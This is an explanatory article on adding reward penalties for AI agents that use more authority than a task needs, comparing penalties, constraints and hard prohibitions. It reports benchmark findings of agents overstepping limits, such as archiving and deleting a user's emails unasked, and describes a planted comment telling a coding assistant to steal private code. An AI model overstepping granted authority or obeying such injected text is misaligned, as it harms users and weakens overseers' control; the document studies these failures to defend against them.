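# Friction in the reward: penalising over-privileged behaviour in reinforcement learning

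## Over-privileged agents and the idea of friction

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a person by using tools to read files, run commands and call outside services. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. A trajectory is a complete attempt, with every action and result, and the policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing its next action. Friction-based reward design changes the scoring rule to take some reward away from trajectories that use more authority (power to read, change or set things in motion) than the task needs. The policy then becomes more likely to produce narrower trajectories, though broader ones remain possible.

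The deduction is based on the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among the design principles for secure systems, with computers shared by many people in mind. One of the paper's examples, in the opening section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, is an airline seat reservation system in which a reservation agent may cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. An administrator of such a system can decide in advance what each role may do. This is harder for a general-purpose AI agent, because the authority it needs changes with every task and it often holds several tools that would do the job.

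### A calendar question and two tools

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. A user asks an agent a question about their calendar. One of the agent's tools can only read the calendar, which is enough to answer the question. Another opens the user's whole workspace, including emails and files, and answers the question just as well. The user sees the same correct reply either way, but with the workspace tool, a mistake or an attacker who had gained control of the agent could also reach the emails and files.

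Excess authority is any authority beyond what the task needs that the agent uses or requests during a trajectory. A trajectory with excess authority is over-privileged, even if the agent completes the task correctly.

Suppose a developer trains the agent on such questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer earns 1 whichever tool the agent uses, so the reward does not push training towards the calendar tool. If the workspace tool succeeded 98 times in 100 and the calendar tool 95 times, the average rewards would be 0.98 and 0.95, and training would push the policy towards the workspace tool. Unless the two tools are equally reliable, a reward for success alone favours the one that works more often, which may well be the one with wider access.

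If the developer subtracts 0.2 whenever the agent uses the workspace tool, the average rewards become 0.95 for the calendar tool and 0.78 for the workspace tool, so training now favours the calendar tool. A correct answer through the workspace tool still earns 0.8, compared with 0 for no answer, so the agent would gain by using it if the calendar tool were out of order. Friction, in this sense, is a finite penalty in the training reward, large enough to put over-privileged trajectories below safe ones but small enough to leave them worth taking when nothing narrower works.

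### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "adding friction to non-safe over-privileged trajectories" dates from August 2026 and comes from *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026). Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to work at a command line and with services reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and outside tools. The phrase describes their reward as a whole, which adds points for completing the task and gathering enough evidence, and subtracts points for several kinds of misconduct. One of these is excess authority, which they measure on six scales. The training algorithm is standard.

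Some additions to a reward only speed up learning and provably leave the best policy unchanged. Tu and Tu point out that their penalties carry no such guarantee, and that they chose them for that reason, because they wanted the model to prefer less authority, not just to learn the task sooner. They also apply least privilege far more finely than an administrator assigning roles could, since the question of how much authority is enough arises each time the model picks a command, a target or a retry. They present the result as an extra layer behind the permission gates and sandboxes that enforce the limits.

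Yang and colleagues had published their study two months earlier, in June. They too trained agents with a reward that ranks success through narrow tools above success through broad ones. Tu and Tu's experiments were already under way by then, and they later used the earlier study's benchmark as an outside test. The word "friction" can mislead, because Yang and colleagues use "execution friction" to mean failed tool calls. In dialogue research, *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses "epistemic friction" to mean a pause to clarify, verify, challenge or refuse before completing a task, and its training method rewards an assistant for pausing at the right moments.

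### How often agents take the broader route

Whether penalising over-privileged behaviour is worth a developer's effort depends on how often agents use privileges they do not need. This is hard to measure in real deployments, because an agent that picks a higher-privilege tool may have had good reason to think a lower-privilege one would fail. Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, to rule out that explanation. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privilege and three with higher, any of which can complete the task on its own.

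The whole design depends on that last condition, so they checked it twice. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, judged each tool, and they kept a tool only if both models found it fully sufficient for the task. Two human reviewers with experience in AI safety then reviewed the remaining scenarios and removed any in which a narrow tool fell short, a broad tool was uniquely capable or the difference in privilege was unclear. An automated check also removed scenarios whose wording made the narrow tools look weak.

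The scenarios span eight fields, from databases to healthcare, and cover five kinds of over-privileged behaviour. An agent may use administrator rights where ordinary ones would do, affect more people or systems than the task concerns, make a lasting change where a temporary one would be enough, skip a validation or approval step, or retrieve more data than it needs.

The agent then works for up to five turns. During these turns, the simulation returns temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection, when the agent calls lower-privilege tools. The agent can retry the same tool, try another lower-privilege tool, switch to a higher-privilege one, or stop if it has finished. The main measure is the over-privileged tool use rate (OPUR), which is the share of test cases in which the agent uses a higher-privilege tool while a sufficient lower-privilege one remains untried.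 Yang and colleagues also count how many different lower-privilege tools the agent tried before it switched to a higher-privilege one. A count of zero means that the agent tried no lower-privilege tools first.

Of the eleven models tested, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest OPUR at 64.9%, followed by LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Six models exceeded 30%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Small size doesn't fully explain the high OPURs, since Qwen3.5-397B, which has roughly fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, also exceeded 30%.

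At least among the better models, agents turn to broad tools more often after narrow ones fail than as a first choice. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 scenarios. It switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35, for a total of 53 over-privileged cases out of 544, or just under 10%. A test of first choices alone would have found only 5 of these, a rate below 1%. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns in DeepSeek-v3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and the Qwen models. They suggest that repeated errors reduce an agent's confidence in the narrow tools. This is plausible, but their experiment only recorded what the agents did, so it can't confirm the explanation.

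This measure is strict. After two narrow tools fail, an agent does not know that the third would work, and an engineer in a hurry might also use the administrator account. The benchmark counts the move as over-privileged because the third tool was designed to be sufficient and the agent never tried it, though doing so would have taken only one more turn. That standard seems fair for a calendar lookup but less obviously so for an outage in which every minute counts. The models did escalate more in infrastructure scenarios, where DeepSeek-v3.2's rate reached 46.4%, against 25.4% in coding.

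Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged behaviour when Yang and colleagues tested it on two small models. They used AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but OPUR rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. On Ministral-8B, OPUR fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense because a request like the calendar question is harmless, so an agent trained to refuse harmful requests has no reason to refuse it.

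### Newer agents

The eleven models in that test are no longer the newest, but the problem persists. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. The company's head of safety systems told reporters that in those tests the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*.

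Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who published AuthorizationBench in October, report public measurements of recent agents in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The paper opens with a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a few promotions, which loses nothing of value but goes beyond her request.

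In this example, the user never granted the action, whereas in ToolPrivBench the agent had permission to use all six tools and the only question was whether it needed the broad ones. Tu and Tu class both cases as excess authority, which they describe as authority that the user did not grant or the task does not need. But the two benchmarks measure different things, so a lower figure on one than on the other is not a sign of progress.

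Zhang and colleagues expanded 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions would exceed it. Their sandbox does not block those actions, but every task can be completed without them. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools), producing 6,864 trajectories. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of them. Across the 24 configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

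| Model | Beyond authorization, low effort (%) | Beyond authorization, high effort (%) | Tasks completed, both efforts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0 | 13.9 | 95.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7 | 19.6 | 83.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 94.8 |

More reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol but made Claude Sonnet 5 worse, and the effects cancelled out across all four models. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

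A further 87 pairs compared malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings with everyday pressures, such as a permitted procedure that takes more steps than an available shortcut. Everyday pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%). *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) also treats overstepping as a failure that can occur without an attacker, because extra access looks useful to the agent. It adds a warning for anyone trying to train the habit away, since a set-up that separated planning from execution drifted less but its rate of clean completions fell sharply.

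These figures depend on what counts as an overstep. A language model judged the AuthorizationBench trajectories, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 97. The judge looked only for the oversteps that Zhang and colleagues had listed for each task, so it may have missed others. *OverAct* (2026), which tests agents on private data, uses a stricter standard. It counts any tool beyond the minimal set that the user's literal words call for, though it acknowledges that a user might not mind some of the excess.

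In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 1,315 trajectories and also completed the task in 1,209 of them. A reward based only on task completion would have given full marks to about 92% of these trajectories.

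## Choosing between a penalty, a constraint and a prohibition

A developer who wants an agent to use less authority can apply a fixed penalty when it uses more than the task needs, train it under a constraint that caps how often this happens, or prohibit the excess by making it impossible. All three can reduce over-privileged behaviour, but they differ in what the agent will still do when overreaching would help it finish the task.

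### The three instruments

Suppose each trajectory has a task reward R and a cost C, where C is 1 if the trajectory is over-privileged and 0 otherwise. E[R] and E[C] are the averages of R and C over the trajectories a policy produces, so E[C] is the fraction of those trajectories that are over-privileged.

With a fixed penalty, the developer picks a number λ, and training looks for the policy that maximises

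E[R] − λE[C].

Here λ is the penalty for one over-privileged trajectory, in units of task reward. It was 0.2 in the calendar example. The formula doesn't contain a target rate for overreach. The agent overreaches as often as is worthwhile under the penalty, and the developer has to measure that rate afterwards.

With a training constraint, the developer picks the rate and lets training find the price. Training maximises E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d, where d is the highest acceptable rate. The usual technique is the Lagrangian method, which charges a penalty as before but adjusts λ along the way. After each batch of trajectories, the training program measures the batch's rate Ĉ and sets

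λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the agent is under it. Suppose d is 0.01, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0. A batch with 21% over-privileged trajectories raises λ to 0.10, and a second batch with 11% raises it to 0.15. A batch with none lowers it by only 0.005, so under a tight limit the price climbs quickly and comes down slowly. Setting η to 0 gives a fixed penalty again.

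A training constraint bounds the average rate of over-privileged trajectories. Under a 1% limit, an agent that runs 10,000 tasks a day can overreach 100 times a day and still comply. It could also comply while overreaching on every request to restore a backup, if those requests make up less than 1% of its work.

A prohibition prevents the agent from carrying out forbidden actions, however much reward they would bring. The developer can withhold the credentials those actions need, or use a program outside the model to check each action before it runs and block the forbidden ones.

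The strength of such a check depends on where it sits. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes an architecture for enforcing rules on agents while they run, ranks an instruction in the prompt as the weakest option. A check in the code that dispatches the agent's actions is better, but the agent may find a way around it. A tool that refuses forbidden actions itself is stronger still, and rules outside the agent's process, such as network policies, are the strongest. A prohibition can stop only the actions that its rules recognise. In a simulated purchasing task, repeated with 50 random seeds, Besanson's checks let no forbidden action through as long as the rules identified forbidden actions exactly. When Besanson added errors to the rules and the enforcement, the remaining violations grew with those errors.

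### When overreaching pays

Suppose overreaching brings the agent an extra reward g, and the scoring rule deducts M with probability p. This probability is below 1 if the scorer misses some cases, or if the rule penalises only overreaching that ends in harm. Overreaching then changes the agent's reward by g − pM on average, so M must exceed g/p to deter it. If g is 1 and p is 0.001, M must exceed 1,000.

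Besanson gives a formal version with two actions. The safe action earns 0, while the risky one earns G with probability 1 − ε and causes a violation with probability ε, which earns nothing and incurs a penalty of M. The risky action's average reward is (1 − ε)G − εM, which is positive whenever ε is less than G/(G + M). With G at 1 and ε at 0.001, the agent breaks even when M is 999. That is one less than in the simpler calculation, because here the agent forfeits its gain when a violation happens. However large M is, a small enough ε makes the risky action the better choice, and the policy that maximises reward will then occasionally break the rule. Besanson concludes that a finite penalty can't, in general, replace a hard constraint, which is a limit that no gain in task reward can offset.

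The argument depends on choosing ε after the developer has fixed M. A developer who knows that the probability never falls below some value can set M high enough to cover it. So the example shows only that no single penalty works for every risk, and Besanson claims no more than that. The problem is serious where nobody can set a lower bound on the probability, as with the chance that a broad credential will leak.

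A very large M also makes training harder. Besanson notes that the numerical conditioning of the reward signal gets worse as M grows, so ordinary differences in reward become hard to resolve beside enormous ones. *SARC* gives no measurement of this, but a small calculation illustrates it. Suppose M is 1,000, ε is 0.001, and the agent takes the risky action in every trajectory of a 100-trajectory batch. About nine batches in ten will contain no violation and have an average reward of 1. Most of the others will contain one violation and average about −9. The risky action therefore appears to carry no penalty in most batches and a very large one in a few, while the difference between finishing a task and failing it is only 1.

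Changing to a training constraint doesn't remove this difficulty. In theory, as Besanson points out, a limit of d = 0 on violations excludes the risky action however large G is. But training has to estimate the violation rate from samples, and in nine batches out of ten the estimate would be exactly zero. Targeting the risky action itself, instead of waiting for the harm, helps. A prohibition does this by blocking the action.

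Friction does something similar, because it penalises the use of authority whether or not harm follows, and a complete log of the trajectory will show that use. If the scorer detects every use, p is 1 and the penalty need only exceed g. In the calendar example, the workspace tool's greater reliability was worth 0.03, so a penalty of 0.2 would deter its use even if the scorer detected only one use in six. The same penalty doesn't deter its use when the calendar tool is out of order, which is acceptable for a calendar lookup but would be a serious fault for an action that no outage could justify.

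### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their main example is to find the x between 0 and π/2 that minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the point where sin x is exactly 0.5, with x about 0.52 and cos x about 0.87.

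Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum jumps to x = 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is 1, its worst value. At c = 1, both ends give the same value. No coefficient gives the constrained solution, 0.52, because the sum is arch-shaped over the whole range and so is lowest at an end. Convex (bowl-shaped) problems normally do have such a coefficient, but deep learning problems are rarely convex.

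How much this matters for excess authority depends on the target. The objection is that a coefficient above 1 drives sin x to zero when the limit allows 0.5. For a developer who wants no excess authority at all, zero is fine. It does harm if the penalty also applies to authority that the task needs, because the agent would then give up legitimate work to avoid the penalty.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that a coefficient sets the trade-off between the main objective and the penalised quantity, not the level that quantity will reach, so developers have to find the right coefficient by trial and error, with a full training run for each attempt. In one example, which they replicated from earlier work, finding the coefficient that would leave half of a network's weights in use took seven runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the same target in one.

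Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, trying 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The average was 54% or lower with the 14 smallest coefficients and 75% or higher with the six largest. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the Lagrangian method, it came within one percentage point of the target 15 times. Its accuracy in those runs was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search between coefficients of 1 and 2.15 might well have found one that worked.

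Accountability is another argument for a constraint over a penalty. An auditor can check a limit such as "at most 1% of trajectories", and raising it to 2% visibly relaxes the rule. Lowering the penalty weight λ from 0.3 to 0.2 also relaxes the rule, but it looks like routine tuning.

The plain Lagrangian method doesn't converge on the trigonometric example, so Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the changes in λ to make it work. They also exempt from their criticism penalties used for soft preferences and penalties that apply only to the amount by which a policy exceeds a limit.

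In constrained reinforcement learning, unlike in the trigonometric example, the penalised problem with the best λ has the same optimal value as the constrained one. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that training can still miss the right policy. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. If it chooses between its two options by tossing a coin at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best it can do.

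No fixed set of weights will train the agent to toss the coin. Suppose it earns 1 point for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step at the first site and λ₂ for each step at the second. If both weights are below 1, its best policy is to return to the base every second step. It then spends only half its time at the two sites combined, short of the required two thirds. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site permanently. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the reward doesn't favour the coin toss over any other policy.

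The Lagrangian method doesn't converge to the coin toss either. The weights keep rising and falling, and the agent switches between policies that meet the requirements only when averaged over time. A developer who stops training and deploys the latest policy may get one that neglects a site. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore include the current weights in the agent's observations and keep updating them during deployment, so that the weights record which site the agent has neglected. They prove that the agent then meets every requirement in the long run, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size.

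The proof assumes bounded rewards, unbiased estimates of how each policy performs, and at least one policy that meets every requirement by some margin. A limit of zero over-privileged trajectories violates the last assumption, since no policy can have a rate below zero. A zero limit also makes the example less relevant, because the agent does not need to mix allowed and forbidden behaviour in exact proportions.

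### The case for a large enough penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, defend a fixed coefficient for chat models trained on human feedback. They use a rectified penalty, one that applies only above the limit:

E[R] − λ max(0, E[C] − d).

This is the kind of penalty that Ramirez and colleagues exempt. If rewards never exceed R_max in size and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under this formula exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much as the best policy that stays within the limit. If R_max is 1 and ε is 0.01, a λ of 100 is enough.

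The theorem applies to the exact optimum, which a real training run can only approximate. The proof also assumes that the best policy within the limit has an average reward of at least zero, though doubling λ removes the need for this assumption. Like a training constraint, the theorem bounds the average cost, not the cost of each response. An ε of 0.001 requires a λ of 1,000, so the penalties are again very large.

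Pandit and colleagues used a moderate λ because a large one made the model less useful. With λ fixed at 30, all the model's responses stayed in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. With λ varying between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts (requests written to trick a model past its safety training) were still unsafe. Their finished model responded safely to 106 of 120 new jailbreak prompts, compared with 22 for a model trained by Safe-RLHF, a method that uses Lagrangian updates. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because they had also replaced the model that scores harm and used the new one to evaluate the results.

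Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, get a similar guarantee by letting the agent observe its accumulated cost so far in the trajectory. The agent receives no penalty while this total stays within a limit c_max, but a penalty of λ times the entire total if it goes over. They prove that the best policy keeps to the limit on average when λ is above some finite value, and in every trajectory when λ is infinite.

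A sufficient finite λ is the difference between the best reward with no limit and the best reward when every trajectory must obey the limit, divided by a measure of slack. The proof assumes that costs are never negative, that trajectories have a maximum length and that training finds the best policy. It also requires the slack to be above zero. When c_max is 0, meaning that no cost is tolerated, there is no slack, so the theorem supports only an infinite penalty, which no finite reward can offset.

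Jiang and colleagues give another formula for λ, which keeps the share of trajectories over the limit at or below α. It divides the same difference in reward by α times c_max. In the calendar example, the difference is 0.03. If one use of the workspace tool has a cost of 1 and c_max is 0.5, any use breaks the limit, and the formula gives a λ of 6 to keep such trajectories to 1%. This value is certain to work, but it can be far larger than the developer needs. In this example, any λ above 0.03 would already make the calendar tool the better choice.

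The two sides agree that a penalty can enforce a limit if it applies only beyond that limit and outweighs what the agent gains by crossing it. They disagree about whether a developer can find such a penalty, and whether training will then find a policy that stays within the limit.

### What happened in experiments

The range of penalty coefficients that work can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area (the Ant-Circle task). With a coefficient of 1, the robot violated the constraint massively, and with a coefficient of 5, it failed to learn the task.

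*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) makes a much fuller comparison using simulated heating and ventilation. The controller had to keep every zone of a building within a comfortable temperature range while minimising energy cost and carbon emissions. The score is a weighted sum of comfort loss (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), so lower scores are better.

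The study started with a controller that plans from a model of the building and doesn't use reinforcement learning. It compared two otherwise identical versions, one that treated the comfort range as a hard limit and one that incurred a penalty for each degree outside the range.

| Treatment of the comfort range | Score in 30 training scenarios (thousandths) | Score in 48 new buildings (thousandths) |
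|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

A large enough penalty matched the hard limit, as the theory predicts. The threshold is the requirement's shadow price, the cost of meeting the requirement by one more unit. If the penalty is below that price, the controller saves money by letting people be cold. Chen and colleagues put the shadow price at about 0.15 on the scale of the score, roughly a quarter of the weight the score gives to comfort. When they recalculated the scores with a comfort weight of 0.006, well below the shadow price, a weak penalty beat the hard limit by 28%, because the score now valued comfort at less than the cost of providing it.

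The shadow price also varied between buildings. A weight of 10,000 was the best penalty in the training scenarios but scored 3.9% worse than the hard limit in the new buildings. A penalty on an agent's authority may also work poorly in new tasks. If the narrow tools are less reliable there than in training, the agent gains more by avoiding them, and a penalty that was large enough in training may be too small.

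Chen and colleagues then trained three controllers by reinforcement learning. The first had a fixed penalty, and the second had a Lagrangian penalty. The third had a projection, a form of prohibition in which a program replaces any action predicted to break the comfort range with the nearest action predicted to stay within it.

| Treatment | Total loss after 50,000 steps | After 1.2 million steps | After 3 million steps | Comfort loss after 3 million steps |
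|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92.3 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Lagrangian penalty | 93.2 | 37.8 | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Projection | 61.4 | 40.0 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The fixed-penalty controller never learned to keep the buildings comfortable, although its penalty was about four times the shadow price. A penalty above that threshold ensures that the best policy obeys the rule, but training may not find that policy. Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak, because all the zones in a building shared one reward and no single zone's discomfort stood out. In the Lagrangian runs, λ (in thousandths) rose from 1 to between 19 and 30 within 400,000 steps, which would have amplified the signal.

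The Lagrangian controller ended with the lowest loss, but its λ was still rising at 3 million steps because comfort loss during training fell below the target only in batches where the simulated building was almost empty. Late in training, comfort loss also rose slowly on the test scenarios while it was still falling on the training scenarios.

The projection kept the buildings comfortable from the start, but energy use and emissions worsened after about 1.3 million steps. Chen and colleagues did not find the cause. They suggest that training may have credited the action the policy proposed, even though the building received the substitute. If that is right, a developer who blocks tool calls during an agent's training should return a visible refusal rather than silently swap in another action.

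This is limited evidence about AI agents. It comes from a single heating simulator, with two runs per treatment in the longer training, and heating a building has little in common with choosing between tools. It does show that the instrument that works best for a planner with a good model need not work best for a learner.

### Combining a price with a prohibition

A developer can penalise the use of most kinds of authority and prohibit the few that are too dangerous to allow at any penalty. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes such a design. The paper reports no experiments, and the numbers in its worked example come from a short illustrative simulation.

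The agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can request more, up to a maximum set by its owner. Each extra piece of authority is a temporary lease that draws on a budget for as long as it is held, and the budget refills over time. Before choosing an action, the agent's planner (the part that decides what to do next) can check how much of the budget each option would use. These deductions apply at the time of use, whereas friction is a penalty applied during training. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a planner has no inherent reason to save its budget and suggest using the same deductions as a training reward in a later study.

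The cost depends on how powerful the authority is and how close the agent is to a dangerous combination. Reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The dangerous combination has three properties, which are exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a channel for sending information out or changing things. An agent that has all three could read a malicious instruction, collect private data and send it to an attacker. If φ is the share of these properties already present, the design multiplies the cost by

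1/(1 − φ).

With one property present, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. With all three, the formula would give infinity, but the system checks for this combination before applying the formula and refuses the request, however large the budget.

Parkinson and colleagues apply this to a coding assistant that has to fix a failing build in a public software repository. The assistant has already read public comments, which count as untrusted input, so the penalty for reading the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds an outside channel and raises the multiplier to 3, so the penalty for reading and writing together is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The assistant reads first, requests write access only after finding the fault, and gives it back after six minutes. The total penalty is 93 units. Holding both kinds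 of access for 20 minutes from the start would have brought a penalty of 240 units.

In another part of the example, a malicious comment tells the assistant to collect the user's private code and publish it. The penalty slows the assistant because it grows with each recent request, but the assistant still gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out. The prohibition stops the theft, because publishing the code would add the third property and the system refuses. It refuses again after the read access has lapsed, because the assistant may still have the private code in its context.

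These guarantees hold whatever the prices are, provided that every route to a resource passes through the system that issues the leases and the three properties are labelled correctly. The prices only affect how the agent spends its budget. The budget limits how much authority the agent can hold and for how long, but not how much harm it can do with that authority, since a leak can take seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore say that authority whose misuse nobody can undo should fall under the prohibition or require approval for each use.

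### A rule for choosing

The choice depends mainly on whether the harm can be undone and how often a task gives the agent a good reason to exceed the usual limits. Where the harm is permanent and no task justifies it, as with deleting a company's only backup, the developer should prohibit the action outside the model. Neither a penalty nor a training constraint is enough, because the agent will still take the action if the gain outweighs the penalty, and a constraint on the average number of violations allows some unless the limit is zero. Training can't verify from samples that a limit of zero has been met.

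Some actions can cause permanent harm but are sometimes needed for a task, such as sending confidential files to an outside auditor. The prohibition on these actions should stay in place, and a person should lift it for one use at a time. This works only if requests to lift it are rare. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, and people who approve nearly everything are a weak safeguard. A penalty in training can help by making the agent less likely to ask when it could do the task with less access.

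Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements and penalties for preferences, which is sensible for harms that people can repair. If good exceptions are rare, or if the damage builds up with repetition, the developer can usually name an acceptable rate and make it explicit in a training constraint. For example, retrieving a few more customer records than needed may matter little once, but it would matter a great deal if an agent did it thousands of times.

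If good exceptions are common, a fixed penalty works better, because the developer wants the agent to weigh the need each time. For the calendar question, any penalty between 0.03 (the workspace tool's usual advantage) and 0.98 (the reward for using it when nothing else works) would work, so the exact figure hardly matters. The range shrinks as the calendar tool becomes less reliable. If the calendar tool worked only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 0.48 to keep the agent from going straight to the workspace tool.

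## Defining and measuring excess authority

In the calendar example, the developer could subtract 0.2 for using the workspace tool because someone had already decided that it was the broader of the two tools and that the narrower one was enough. Any penalty on excess authority similarly needs a way to measure how much authority the agent used and a reference point to compare it with. Neither is obvious when an agent writes its own commands, because the same command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another, and an edit that one task requires may be unwarranted in the next.

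### Six scores and an envelope

Tu and Tu give every action six scores between 0 and 1. The scores cover writing (changing files or records), execution (running code), external reach (contacting anything at or beyond the edge of the agent's environment), secrets (reading sensitive data), scope (how widely the effects spread) and persistence (leaving changes that outlast the operation).

A program called the broker sits between the agent and its tools and assigns the scores by fixed rules. Before an action runs, the broker scores it from the command, including flags, file paths and any chained commands. For an MCP call, it examines which tool the agent chose and how broad the arguments are. The action then runs in a sandbox, and the broker scores it again from its effects, using changed files, process activity, service records and access to sensitive paths. On each scale, the broker keeps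 the larger of the two scores.

The two audits catch different things. A script named "format" might delete files, which only the second audit would show. A command that the sandbox blocks has no effects, so only the first audit shows what the agent was trying to do.

The trajectory's score on each scale is the highest that any of its actions reached. Each task also has a sufficient-authority envelope, a reviewed set of six numbers stating how much authority of each kind is enough. The excess on each scale is

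max(trajectory score − envelope, 0).

In one of Tu and Tu's examples, the agent has to read a bug report and suggest a patch. It only needs to read, so any write is excessive. Suppose the agent reads the report and then edits the source code. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Writing | Execution | External reach | Secrets | Scope | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
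| Reading the report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The edit, before it runs | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| The edit, after it runs | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Whole trajectory | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Envelope for suggesting a patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Excess when suggesting a patch | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Envelope for fixing the bug | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
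| Excess when fixing the bug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scope score rises from 0.1 to 0.2 because the edit turned out to change two files instead of one. If the user had asked the agent to fix the bug, the same trajectory would have no excess.

The envelope for fixing the bug allows more writing than the agent used, and some execution for running tests. Subtraction gives −0.1 for writing and −0.3 for execution, and the formula sets both to zero. Without this step, unused allowances could offset overreach elsewhere. If the agent had also opened a password file with a secrets score of 0.3, the six unclipped differences would sum to −0.1, and the trajectory would look more restrained than the task required.

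Excess authority includes blocked attempts as well as successful ones. If the sandbox had stopped the edit in the first task, the files would be unharmed, but the scores from the first audit would stand, with an excess of 0.5 for writing and 0.4 for persistence. The policy would still have proposed the edit, and training acts on what the policy proposes. If blocked attempts were not penalised, the agent could keep making them, and its restraint would depend entirely on the sandbox catching every one.

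The measure leaves out authority that an agent holds but never tries to use, such as an administrator's password it keeps throughout a task. *CreepScope* (2026) measures this. At each step, it subtracts the smallest set of permissions the step needs from those the agent could reach. A separate calculation also subtracts those that later steps will need, so permission to send an email at the end of a task doesn't count as excess before then. Authority the agent uses or tries to use is usually a better target for a training penalty, because the developer normally decides what the agent holds. Unused authority matters more when the agent can request access and give it back.

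### Ranking tools instead of scoring actions

Yang and colleagues don't need scores for each action, because they rank the tools by privilege. A choice is over-privileged if some lower-ranked tool is sufficient for the task and the agent has not yet ruled it out. If U is the set of sufficient tools not yet ruled out and p(t) is the privilege level of tool t, choosing tool h is over-privileged when U contains a tool l with

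p(l) < p(h).

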